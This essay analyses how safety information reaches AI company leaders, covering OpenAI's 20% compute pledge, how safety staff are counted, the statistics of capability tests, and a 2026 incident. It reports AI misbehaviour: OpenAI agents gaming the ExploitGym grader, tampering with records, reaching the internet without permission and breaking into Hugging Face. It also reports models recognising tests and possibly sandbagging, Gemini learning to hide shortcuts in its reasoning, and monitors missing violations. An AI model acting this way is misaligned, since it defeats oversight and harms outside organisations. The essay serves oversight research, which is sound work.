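A safety team's compute allocation depends partly on who argues for it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, helped lead the Superalignment team but stopped working at the company after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn 2024), a Fortune investigation of the team's compute, relied on six sources. Five thought the shortage got worse after Sutskever stopped working there, and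 sources said he had been the only team member with enough influence to win the argument over chips. The sixth recalled a shortage from the start. If the majority is right, the allocation in early 2024 partly reflected Sutskever's absence, as well as what leaders thought of the research.

Kahn's sources said OpenAI routinely refused the team's flex requests, but they did not give the refusal rate for other teams. Every research group wants more chips than it gets, and if a company refused nine in ten requests from every team, its safety team would still see it as hostile to safety. The complaint is more serious here because OpenAI had publicly promised this team's field a specific share of compute.

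### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, announced the company's Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wrote that OpenAI was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

Round numbers can illustrate how much the possible readings of that sentence differ. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and its fleet grows 2.5-fold a year, to 250, 625 and then about 1,563 units. That rate may be a little low, since Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, put the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, roughly tripling each year, in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026).

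| What "20%" means | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in every year | 20% | 8% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 5 units a year, 20 in total | 5% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| A fifth of the whole fleet, however large it gets | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The percentages are shares of each year's fleet. OpenAI could thus keep a promise that sounds like a fifth of its computing while providing only about 1% of it, or even 0.3%, by the fourth year. Providing a fifth of the whole fleet would take 25 times as much compute over the four years as providing five units a year.

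OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date" in July 2023, which excludes anything it added later. Many people remember the promise as a fifth of all its computing power. The newsletter Tech Brew described it that way in 2026, and the senators who later questioned the company used similar words.

The pledge helped OpenAI attract and keep researchers. Leike said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", AIwire reported. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the team, later said that the pledge was a key part of recruiting many people and that OpenAI had broken it, according to *OpenAI #8*, a blog post summarising an interview with him. Presumably, few people who joined because of the pledge understood it to mean 0.3%.

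### What the team received

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its resources at 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, reproduces the passage.

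It isn't clear which date the 1% to 2% refers to, and the date affects how far the team's compute fell short of the pledge. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. In the worked example, the fleet would have grown to about 215 units by then, so 1% to 2% of it would be two to four units. That is well short of the 20 units the team would have had under the most natural reading of the pledge, but close to the five units a year that OpenAI could claim to have meant. If the percentage refers to the fleet of July 2023, the team had one or two units.

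The old chips would make the shortfall worse. If the four people were counting chips, and the team's chips were a third as fast as the rest of the fleet, 2% of the chips would supply about 0.7% of the computing power, a difference that an executive would not see in a table of chip counts.

The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that a lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. When Leike resigned, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

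It is unclear whether the team could have used 20%. Farrow and Marantz valued the promised compute at potentially more than a billion dollars. The team had about 25 members at the end, so a billion dollars over four years would come to $10 million per person per year, which is a lot for a new group to spend well. But OpenAI had planned from the start to build an automated alignment researcher and then run it with vast amounts of compute. A team with that plan would need far more chips than most teams of its size, though perhaps not in its first year. The team was also asking for more compute than it had, so its ability to use chips was not yet what limited it.

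### OpenAI's reply

In July 2024 five US senators asked in the U.S. Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* whether the company would honour the commitment. If the answer was yes, they asked OpenAI to describe the steps it was taking. They asked what percentage of its computing went to safety research only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could easily avoid giving the number by answering yes.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told US lawmakers in a letter that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The letter also maintained that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman posted the next day that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of "the computing resources"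 to safety efforts across the entire company, as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*. He did not mention that the promise covered only the compute secured by July 2023, so a reader could think he meant 20% of all OpenAI's compute.

OpenAI has a point about the team. In its 2023 announcement, it called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected many teams to contribute. However, the announcement's opening lines mentioned the new team and the 20% in one sentence, as parts of one effort, so the researchers understandably expected most of the compute to be theirs.

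The reply is weaker on what kind of work qualifies. In the announcement, OpenAI set the compute aside for superintelligence alignment and described the team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. A year later the company was talking about safety in general. Under that definition, OpenAI could count filters that stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice towards the 20%, even though it would have been running them anyway. It could then meet its commitment without reallocating any compute.

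### Did leaders lack the number or choose it?

OpenAI's leaders almost certainly knew that the Superalignment team was getting much less than 20%, because they set its budget every quarter and turned down its requests for more. According to Kahn's sources, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in those decisions. Farrow and Marantz report that when Leike complained to her, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If that is accurate, a senior executive knew the allocation was far below the pledge and thought the pledge had been a mistake.

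Most of the sources are anonymous, and the account of Murati's reply does not include her reasons. She may have thought from the beginning that 20% was impossible, which would mean OpenAI published a number that one of its top executives did not believe. Or she may have concluded it later, when demand for ChatGPT had used up the spare chips, which would mean nobody told the public that circumstances had changed.

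It is less clear that anyone knew what share of OpenAI's total compute went to safety, the figure the company defended in 2024. To calculate it, someone would have had to define safety work, label thousands of jobs and decide how to count those with two purposes. OpenAI did not tell the senators how much compute it had used for safety so far, and there is no public sign that it had a figure. Altman and Kwon may have assured lawmakers and the public that the company was keeping its promise without knowing whether it was.

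Leaders also had little reason to find out. A precise definition would have shown either that OpenAI was behind or that the promise was much smaller than people thought. While the promise stayed vague, employees could believe it meant a larger commitment than the finance team planned for. The public record doesn't show that anyone intended this, and a hurried announcement would have been just as vague.

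### A "low double-digit percentage"

In October 2026, OpenAI's Kwon told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the share of the company's total computing power used to improve the alignment of its models had "substantially increased" and was now a "low double-digit percentage", according to the Australian technology magazine Information Age. He had flown to Sydney to apologise to the inquiry after OpenAI's agents broke into Australian government websites, as described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

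If this means at least 10%, OpenAI may now be far exceeding its 2023 pledge, which it failed to keep in the first year. This assumes that "alignment" covers roughly the same work as it did then. In the worked example, OpenAI's fleet in October 2026 would be nearly 20 times as large as in July 2023, so 10% of it would be almost 200 units. Even on the most demanding literal reading, the pledge requires only 20 units.

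A chief executive could not tell from Kwon's figure alone whether the news was good. Kwon gave no earlier percentage for comparison, so the share could have risen from 2% or from 9%. It is also unclear whether he meant compute granted to teams or compute they used, and whether the figure was an average over months or a peak during a crisis.

Monitoring could account for much of the total. OpenAI announced in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was putting significantly more compute into chain-of-thought monitoring. Suppose a monitor uses a tenth as much compute per token as the model it reads. If it read everything that every model wrote, it would use about 9% of all compute, not counting any research experiments. Such monitoring can catch dangerous behaviour and may be the best use of that compute. But it mainly covers the models a company already has, while the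 2023 pledge was for research on how to control much more capable ones.

OpenAI was more specific about one safety project, the review of old training and testing logs that it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company is searching about 50 petabytes of records going back to November 2025. OpenAI said on 30 September that this takes about 7,000 GB200 and GB300 GPUs and costs "over half a million dollars a day" (quoted in Zahn, *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*).

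These two numbers are consistent. Running 7,000 GPUs around the clock provides 168,000 GPU-hours a day, so $500,000 a day is about $3 per GPU-hour, a believable rental price for recent Nvidia chips. If OpenAI had counted two-GPU modules instead, there would be 14,000 GPUs at about $1.50 an hour, which seems low, so it probably counted GPUs.

OpenAI also didn't say how it calculated the cost. It could have used what it pays its cloud providers, its own spending on hardware and electricity, or what the chips would have earned by serving customers. It gave the number of GPUs it set aside, but not how busy they are. OpenAI also didn't make clear whether the review counts as alignment, security or incident response. All three labels would be defensible, because AI models do most of the reading in several passes before human investigators look at individual cases.

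The label makes little difference to Kwon's percentage, however. Each of these chips draws nearly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment in the rack. With some allowance for cooling, 7,000 of them need about 15 megawatts, which is less than 1% of the 1.9 gigawatts that Friar reported for 2025. A project that costs more than $180 million a year is therefore a small part of Kwon's low double-digit percentage, and outsiders know almost nothing about the rest.

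### Who counts as safety staff

Counting safety staff involves the same problem of definition, and companies keep worse records of staff time than of compute. A computer cluster can log every chip-hour, but a researcher who divides her week between safety and product work usually doesn't record how much time she spent on each.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 400 work in research. Depending on the definition, any of these groups might count as safety staff:

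| Group | People | Part of research? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who study how to control future models | 20 | Yes |
| Testers who run dangerous-capability evaluations | 30 | Yes |
| Engineers who train products, including to refuse harmful requests | 100 | Yes |
| Staff who stop customers from misusing products | 50 | No |
| Security staff | 60 | No |

A former employee who cares about future models would count 20 people out of 1,000 and report that 2% of staff work on safety. The head of research might add the testers and divide by the size of her own department, which gives 50 out of 400, or 12.5%. A spokesperson could count everyone in the table and report 26% of all employees. If the engineers spend only a quarter of their time on refusals, counting just that time lowers the 26% to 18.5%.

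None of these people is lying, and the best definition depends on the decision it is used for. A chief executive who wants to know whether the company can test its next model before Friday needs the number of testers, and perhaps how many of them are away, rather than the 26% figure.

Counts become even harder to follow when a company reorganises. After Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, it disbanded the Superalignment team and told the remaining members that it was moving them to other teams. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded them into its wider research arm. On an organisation chart, the team's headcount fell from about 25 to zero. That would be only a change on paper if everyone continued the same research elsewhere, but OpenAI would have lost its main group working on superalignment if they all moved to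 product work. There is no public record of what each of them did next.

Companies have good reasons to merge such a team. Safety researchers who sit beside the people training a model can learn about problems early and may persuade them to change something. But after the merger, no manager is responsible for requesting chips for safety work. The board also can no longer track the team's size from year to year, and leaders may get no other measure to replace that imperfect one.

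In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, a team of six or seven people. Tech Brew, summarising The New Yorker's investigation, wrote that OpenAI had closed most of its safety teams. A company representative reportedly replied "That's not, like, a thing" when The New Yorker asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival.

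This remark is weaker evidence than it seems, because it could mean that nobody at OpenAI did such work, but the representative may also not have recognised the term. OpenAI still employed safety researchers in 2026, including Korbak and Balesni, whom it later dismissed. Counting closed teams is a poor way to estimate how many safety staff remain, because a company can close three small teams and hire more people into a fourth.

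Former employees have tried to count people instead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in spring 2024, told Fortune in August of that year that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of AI as capable as humans, and that only about 16 remained. He knew many of them personally, which makes him a better judge than most outsiders. But he had been gone for several months, and people who have left a company are more likely to hear about departures than about new hires. His count also uses a narrow definition of safety work, like the one that gives 2% in the invented company.

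Altman and Brockman responded to Leike's criticism by saying they favoured rigorous testing of models under development, with less emphasis on theories about how to make future models safe. If the invented company followed this plan and moved ten people from research on future models to testing, the narrow share would halve from 2% to 1%, but the head of research would still report 12.5% and the spokesperson would still announce 26%. Critics and executives could then cite correct figures while disagreeing about whether safety staffing had collapsed.

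Comparing companies is even harder, because there seems to be no public survey of safety headcount at several AI companies that uses a single definition. The closest substitute is Stephen McAleese's estimate for the whole field. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he put the number of people worldwide working full time on technical AI safety at about 600, with another 500 on related work such as policy. Such estimates depend heavily on guesses about large companies, whose websites rarely show who works on what.

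A chief executive has less excuse for not knowing how many people at her company work on safety. She could ask every research manager to list the people who spend at least half their time on each type of safety work, and she would probably have a usable table within a week. The managers might inflate their lists if they expected a reward, but she could check the names against the projects those people had worked on. It isn't known whether any leader of a large AI company regularly receives such a table.

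Even a perfect headcount of safety staff would miss the work that AI now does. According to Zahn, OpenAI estimated that one person would need around 66 million years to read as much plain text as its log review covers. A headcount would include only the investigators who check what the models find. It would also leave out the $500,000 a day that OpenAI spends on chips for the review, which would pay 365 more people $500,000 a year each.

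## How dangerous-capability results reach decision-makers

A dangerous-capability evaluation is harder to report than a headcount, because testers have to estimate what a model could do in the world from what it did in a limited number of attempts. The chief executive may see only a one-sentence summary of that estimate.

Suppose the developer in the earlier invented example adds a harder test, in which its model tries to take over a copy of a hospital's computer network. The model makes 50 attempts and fails every time. The result then passes through seven steps, and something can drop out at each:

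| Step | What can get lost | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Test design | Kinds of attack that the test does not cover | Specialists who know how real attackers work |
| Elicitation | What the model could do with better tools or more time | Engineers who set up the runs |
| Scoring | How close the failures came, and how the model achieved any successes | Anyone who reads the transcripts |
| Analyst's judgement | Other explanations of the same score | A second analyst with the same data |
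| Written summary | The number of attempts and the margin of error | The evaluation team, if it sees the summary |
| Safety committee | Members' doubts | The members themselves |
| Release decision | Why the chief executive accepted the remaining risk | The board, if it asks |

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Every policy in METR's first review, in 2024, used capability thresholds. Companies usually define these thresholds by real-world harm. Google's first threshold for cyberattacks, for instance, concerns a model that could give significant help to people planning high-impact attacks. Nobody can measure that help directly without letting criminals use the model, so testers use a laboratory substitute, such as an attack on a copy of a hospital network. The copy has no employees,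 so the test can't show whether the model could trick a nurse into revealing a password.

### What fifty failures can show

A model that fails 50 times in a row may still have a success rate above zero. If its chance of succeeding on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 50 straight failures is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is 5.8%. Statisticians call 5.8% the 95% upper bound, because at any higher success rate, 50 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, 6%.

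A 6% success rate may sound low, but an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once:

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 new attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.75% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

An analyst could accurately summarise any row of this table as "no evidence of capability". An executive who reads only that summary cannot tell whether the model failed ten times or 3,000 times.

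The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the testers instead built ten different networks and let the model attack each five times. If the model either can or can't break into a given network, repeating the attack adds almost no information, and the testers effectively have only ten trials. The model might then be able to break into as many as 26% of such networks, though the summary would still report 0 out of 50.

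The upper bound isn't the best guess, however, and a committee that treated it as one would hold back almost every model. Transcripts can narrow the range. If no attempt got past the first of eight stages in the attack, the true success rate is probably far below 6%. If 30 attempts reached the eighth stage, the model might succeed often with slightly better tools. The score is zero in both cases, so the summary also needs to say how far the attempts got.

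### Weak elicitation and models that recognise tests

A test score, even if calculated perfectly, applies only to the conditions in which the testers ran the model. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may fail a test by refusing to attempt it, so OpenAI runs some cyber tests without the filters it uses in its products. Better tools or more time can also change the score. In the earlier example, they raised it from three successes to twelve.

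Testers can also easily overlook what agents can do together. Wijk and colleagues found that agents on OpenAI's unauthorised message board reached milestones as a group that they could not have reached alone, so fifty attempts by isolated agents would not have revealed this ability.

Some models also detect that they are being tested. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI studied how often six of its models wrote down this suspicion. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions that OpenAI examined from its coding tool, Codex. These figures exclude any suspicion that a model did not write down.

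A model that recognises a test could fail it deliberately. Suppose a model's true success rate at the hospital test is 10%. If it always tries, the chance of 50 straight failures is 0.5%. If it deliberately fails in 70% of its attempts, its success rate in the test falls to 3%, and the chance of 50 straight failures rises to 22%. The testers could not tell from the score alone whether the model lacked the ability or was failing on purpose.

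Models can recognise a test without failing it on purpose, and the OpenAI figures don't show that any model failed on purpose. If a model tried to, its written reasoning would often reveal the attempt. In a study covered by Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, researchers instructed 13 models to change how they wrote their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases.

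The newest of those 13 models was GPT-5.2, and later evidence is less reassuring. TNW (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. The UK AI Security Institute ran a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra for violations. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the agent's actions, and 51% when it could also read the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI's system card, its published account of the model's tests and safeguards, did not explain the difference or give the number of cases. A convincing explanation from the agent may have misled the monitor, but nobody has established this.

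### ExploitGym and the missing check

A score can also be too high because the model cheated. In the benchmark ExploitGym, an AI agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. Its 898 tasks use real flaws in ordinary programs, in the core of the Linux operating system, and in V8, which runs code in web browsers. *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, cautions that a higher score reflects stronger attacking abilities or greater risk, not necessarily a better or safer model.

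In July 2026, agents at OpenAI worked out from public code how the benchmark generates its flags, which let them produce the flag for any task without exploiting the software. The benchmark's designers had expected models to look for shortcuts. In *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, Jingxuan He, one of the University of California, Berkeley researchers who built the benchmark, told Doan and Anderson that his team had included a mechanism to detect them. The published version checks that the flag is correct and that the agent used the intended flaw to get it, but OpenAI's version checked only the flag.

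The agents had read about the second check and did not know OpenAI had left it out. Most of them already had the right flag but believed the grader would reject it. They kept looking for ways to fool the grader, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The benchmark also contained tasks that may be impossible to solve. OpenAI found during its investigation that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Some are impossible because the designers mistakenly specified a flaw that cannot be exploited in the way the task requires. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

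How badly the score could have misled a leader depends on what the agents submitted. Suppose a model can really solve 400 of the tasks, a score of 45%. If its agents had also submitted generated flags for the other 498, OpenAI's grader would have given it 100%. A leader who saw only that number would have concluded that the model could exploit practically any known flaw, including some that cannot be exploited.

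If the agents had held back the generated flags, the leader would have seen 45% and concluded that the model failed more often than it succeeded. That score would have understated the model's ability. If all 198 unsolved tasks were impossible, the model would have solved 57% of the solvable tasks. The leader would not have learned from either score that the agents could get out of their test environment and into another company's systems, which mattered far more to a decision about safeguards than the difference between 45% and 57%.

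An analyst could have caught the false 100% by comparing it with earlier results, since no OpenAI model had ever solved more than 700 tasks, or 78%. But OpenAI reported the number of unsolved tasks only after the incident, and it's unclear whether anyone had compiled it in July. Reading the transcripts would have been the surest check. Some agents tried to tamper with their records, but according to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read, and the agents' reasoning was very explicit about the deception. However, the transcripts were extremely long, and there were far too many for people to read without help from other AI models.

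Cheating is common enough in other tests that an unexamined score deserves some suspicion. TNW's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind asked 100 agents to prove mathematical conjectures and warned them that any attempt to bypass verification would be detected and receive no credit. NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to write scoring rules that measure what they intend to measure and resist gaming. OpenAI's missing check shows that a good benchmark can lose these protections when it is copied without its full scoring rules.

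### Google's training error

Companies also watch for cheating during training, when they can still correct it. Chain-of-thought monitoring makes cheating fairly easy to spot as long as a model writes openly about its shortcuts. An executive might therefore see a chart of openly discussed shortcuts and treat it as a measure of how honestly the model works.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which such a chart would have been badly misleading. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

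If these percentages are shares of all the shortcuts the model took, then out of every 100 shortcuts before the error, it openly discussed about 89 and hid 11. For every 100 it took before the error, it took about 55 afterwards, openly discussing about 35 and hiding 20. The total would then have fallen by 45% while the chart showed a 61% improvement, and the number of hidden shortcuts would have nearly doubled.

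If the percentages were shares of all tasks, the result would be worse, because hidden shortcuts would have more than tripled. The total would also have risen, unless the model had openly discussed shortcuts in more than about 41% of tasks before the error. Under either reading, part of what the model learned was to hide the behaviour that Google wanted to remove.

Google could discover this only because it could identify shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention. A company that relied entirely on reading its model's reasoning would have recorded a success, and its leaders would have had no reason to question it. The engineers who ran the training were best placed to notice the misplaced penalty, but engineers have little reason to look for a fault when a chart shows a steep fall.

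Google gave the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. At least one person who oversees another AI company, Paul Christiano of the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, knows about the general problem. He explained in lectures that penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly (introduced in Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Before accepting a chart of visible cheating, a director who knows this can ask how the company counts cheating that models hide.

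### When tests no longer settle a threshold

Tests can show that a model is well below a threshold as long as the model fails most of them. Once it passes nearly all of them, the company has to build harder tests or ask people to judge whether it has crossed the threshold. By 2026, system cards described such judgements.

According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model did so well on most of the company's automated tests of AI research that the tests could no longer show it was below the company's next capability threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff instead. None of the 16 participants believed that better tools could turn the model into a full replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

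Zero out of 16 has the same limitation as zero out of 50. If the participants had been a random sample of suitable staff, up to 17% of their colleagues could still have disagreed. The participants' lack of independence is probably a bigger problem than sampling error, because they worked for a company that would have faced extra safety requirements if they had answered yes, and they could discuss the model with one another. But they had used the model for real research, so they knew things about its strengths and weaknesses that no automated test had measured. Their opinion is useful evidence if leaders know that it is an opinion, which they can't tell from a summary that puts the model "below the threshold".

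Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes what the company calls holistic assessments, in which staff consider many kinds of evidence together. In one, they concluded that AI has not significantly sped up AI research from end to end, although it is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. What counts as "significantly" is a matter of judgement, and two experienced researchers could disagree about it after seeing the same evidence.

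In his review *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi saw a trend towards such assessments at every company. He argued that they work if a company has a strong safety culture and respects the purpose of its rules, and fail completely if its leaders only want to look safe. The decisions at the three main companies had seemed reasonable to him so far, but he complained that none of the companies would commit to anything in advance, which makes it hard for a board to show that leadership has broken a rule.

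Judgement can also lead to more caution. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied the safeguards for its "High" capability level, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google likewise could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the company's first thresholds for cyberattacks and biological information, and added protections.

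These decisions treated uncertainty as a reason to act, which protects leaders against an overly optimistic test result. But "cannot rule out" could mean either that the model narrowly missed the threshold or that the testers learned almost nothing about how close it was. An executive would need to know which when deciding how much to spend on safeguards.

### Less time for testing

Extra time lets testers make more attempts and improve their tools. A team that can run the hospital test ten times a day can make 50 attempts in five days and 300 in thirty. If the model never succeeds, the longer test lowers the upper bound on its success rate from 5.8% to 1%. The extra weeks may also give someone time to read the transcripts and discover that the model was refusing to try.

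The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing time for some models from months to days. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said testers had found some of that model's dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts can be true, since a computer can repeat an old test in an hour but people still need time to work out what the test has missed.

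That same month, METR published a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR had received access about three weeks before release, and it warned that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and only with simple tools. An executive who heard only that an outside organisation had evaluated o3 would not know about these limitations.

The Opus 4.6 system card describes two other effects of limited time. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used the model to debug the software used to test it and to analyse results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could exploit this to influence the tools meant to measure it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested the model and found that it often mentioned being in a test. Apollo believed it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a significant amount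 of time, so it gave no formal assessment.

Leaders sometimes allow more time for safety work. According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and run more safety tests, after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. The pause was expensive, so at least in that case a worrying test result reached people with the authority to change the schedule.

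### What committees see and the public does not

AI companies can reasonably object that outsiders judge their decisions from summaries. Google DeepMind describes its model cards as summaries of longer safety reports. Argon's card has 14 pages and its report has 217, so a critic who reads only the card may miss a good answer to their criticism. Details that would help attackers or reveal how a model works may not appear in either document.

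A company may have tested a model even if it published no safety documentation. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, but a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had gone through pre-release testing, including internal evaluations. Fortune also reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. OpenAI's leaders might still have received internal results for GPT-4.1, but outsiders had no way to check.

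The committees can almost certainly see more than outsiders. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, could ask an engineer for the transcripts behind a score. No outsider can do that without the company's permission. In meetings, members can also hear doubts that nobody would put in a public document.

But executives may not read everything they receive. At two minutes a page, the Argon report would take more than seven hours to read. Its section on whether the model recognised tests of chemical and biological risks, or deliberately did badly on them, is less than a page long, although its findings affect how much confidence to place in the other test results.

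More detail also cannot correct an error made before the report was written. If a grader accepts stolen flags, the committee receives the same false score as the public. To catch this, members would have to ask how the model obtained its answers. No company seems to publish how often its safety committee has requested raw transcripts, sent a test back or changed a recommendation as a result. Those figures would be useful evidence for the companies' case.

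The chief executive receives the committee's recommendation along with information that the committee may not have, such as a competitor's release date. The final decision might therefore differ from the recommendation, for good or bad reasons. If the board hears about the recommendation and the decision only in the chief executive's words, it cannot compare them. The same problem arises in the later dispute over safety approvals for GPT-4.

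Testers' uncertainty sometimes reaches the people who decide. According to Rodriguez, testers found that Astra recognised tests about half the time, and they told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe. OpenAI then released it. If that account is right, the testers' doubt reached the company undistorted before the decision, and the company chose to accept the risk.

OpenAI could defend such a decision by pointing to the protections in its products. After the Hugging Face incident, it measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A leader could reasonably approve a model on that basis without believing the model itself was harmless, but she would still need to know how many attempts the comparison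 used and whether the model had recognised it as a test.

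## Warnings that did not reach leaders in 2026

Some warnings come from what a model does during a test rather than from its score. OpenAI staff noticed the company's AI agents behaving strangely at least three times before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI's published technical report on the attack gives enough dates to work out how long the agents kept running after each warning sign.

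### From the first observation to the alarm

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It left a note on a server that many agents shared: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI's account does not mention any response.

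On 27 June a security tool raised an alert that something in the research network was scanning other machines. On-call staff traced the scanning to a run of ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark. They found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

Heavy use by the agents made the server fail late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the server offline, and a rebuilt one was running about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. But at that point, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed.

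OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems. The alarm that finally led OpenAI to stop them came on 19 July, 54 days after the first observation and 22 days after the on-call decision.

The table gives the main failure at each step. Recognition failed if people saw something but missed how serious it was, and transmission failed if a fact did not reach the people who needed it. Authority failed if it was unclear who had to decide.

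| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did | Main failure | Days until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team had seen the message board and forbidden internet access | Nothing that OpenAI has reported | Recognition | 54 |
| 27 June | On-call staff had linked the board to a hacking test | Advised that the test could continue | Authority | 22 |
| 5 July | Responders had found the server takeover, but their leaders did not know about the board | Repaired and rebuilt the server | Transmission | 14 |
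| 7 July | Probably the same as on 5 July | Restarted the tests | Authority | 12 |

These labels are judgements, and the first is the least certain. The team may have understood what it was seeing and told someone who ignored it, in which case that person, rather than the team, failed to recognise the problem. A note asking for a missing file does look harmless, and the agents had used passwords that OpenAI had given them to write the early notes. The internet access is harder to excuse because it broke a rule and was easy to recognise as a problem.

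The on-call staff in June understood more than anyone before them is known to have understood, but they let the run continue. They could easily have taken an alert about hacking as a sign that the test was working, because ExploitGym measures how well a model can hack. If such alerts came every day, a rule to stop each time would also soon have ended the tests. OpenAI hasn't published how often they came.

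It is also unclear who decided to let the run continue. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote that on-call staff "determined" that it could continue, whereas OpenAI used the word "advised". If they only advised, someone else could have overruled them, and the public record doesn't identify that person. OpenAI later introduced rules on escalation and on who may stop a run, which it probably would not have needed if everyone had known in June who had that authority. Still, a more senior person with the same facts might well have made the same choice.

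The failure of 5 July is the strangest of the four because on-call responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, yet the information had not reached the people in charge of their work. It probably had only one or two levels to travel, far fewer than in the long chains of managers in Williamson's model. The table of key events at the end of OpenAI's report includes the server failure and the 19 July alarm, but not the May observation or the June decision.

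### What the missing fact would have changed

OpenAI's responders quickly closed the holes that agents had used to take over a server. They could do this knowing only about the takeover. If leaders had also known that agents had been trading messages for weeks, they would have had reason to ask whether the agents would do it again elsewhere. The research model behind most of the attack had trained while the first message board existed, and agents running on that model had a second board working about a day after the tests restarted.

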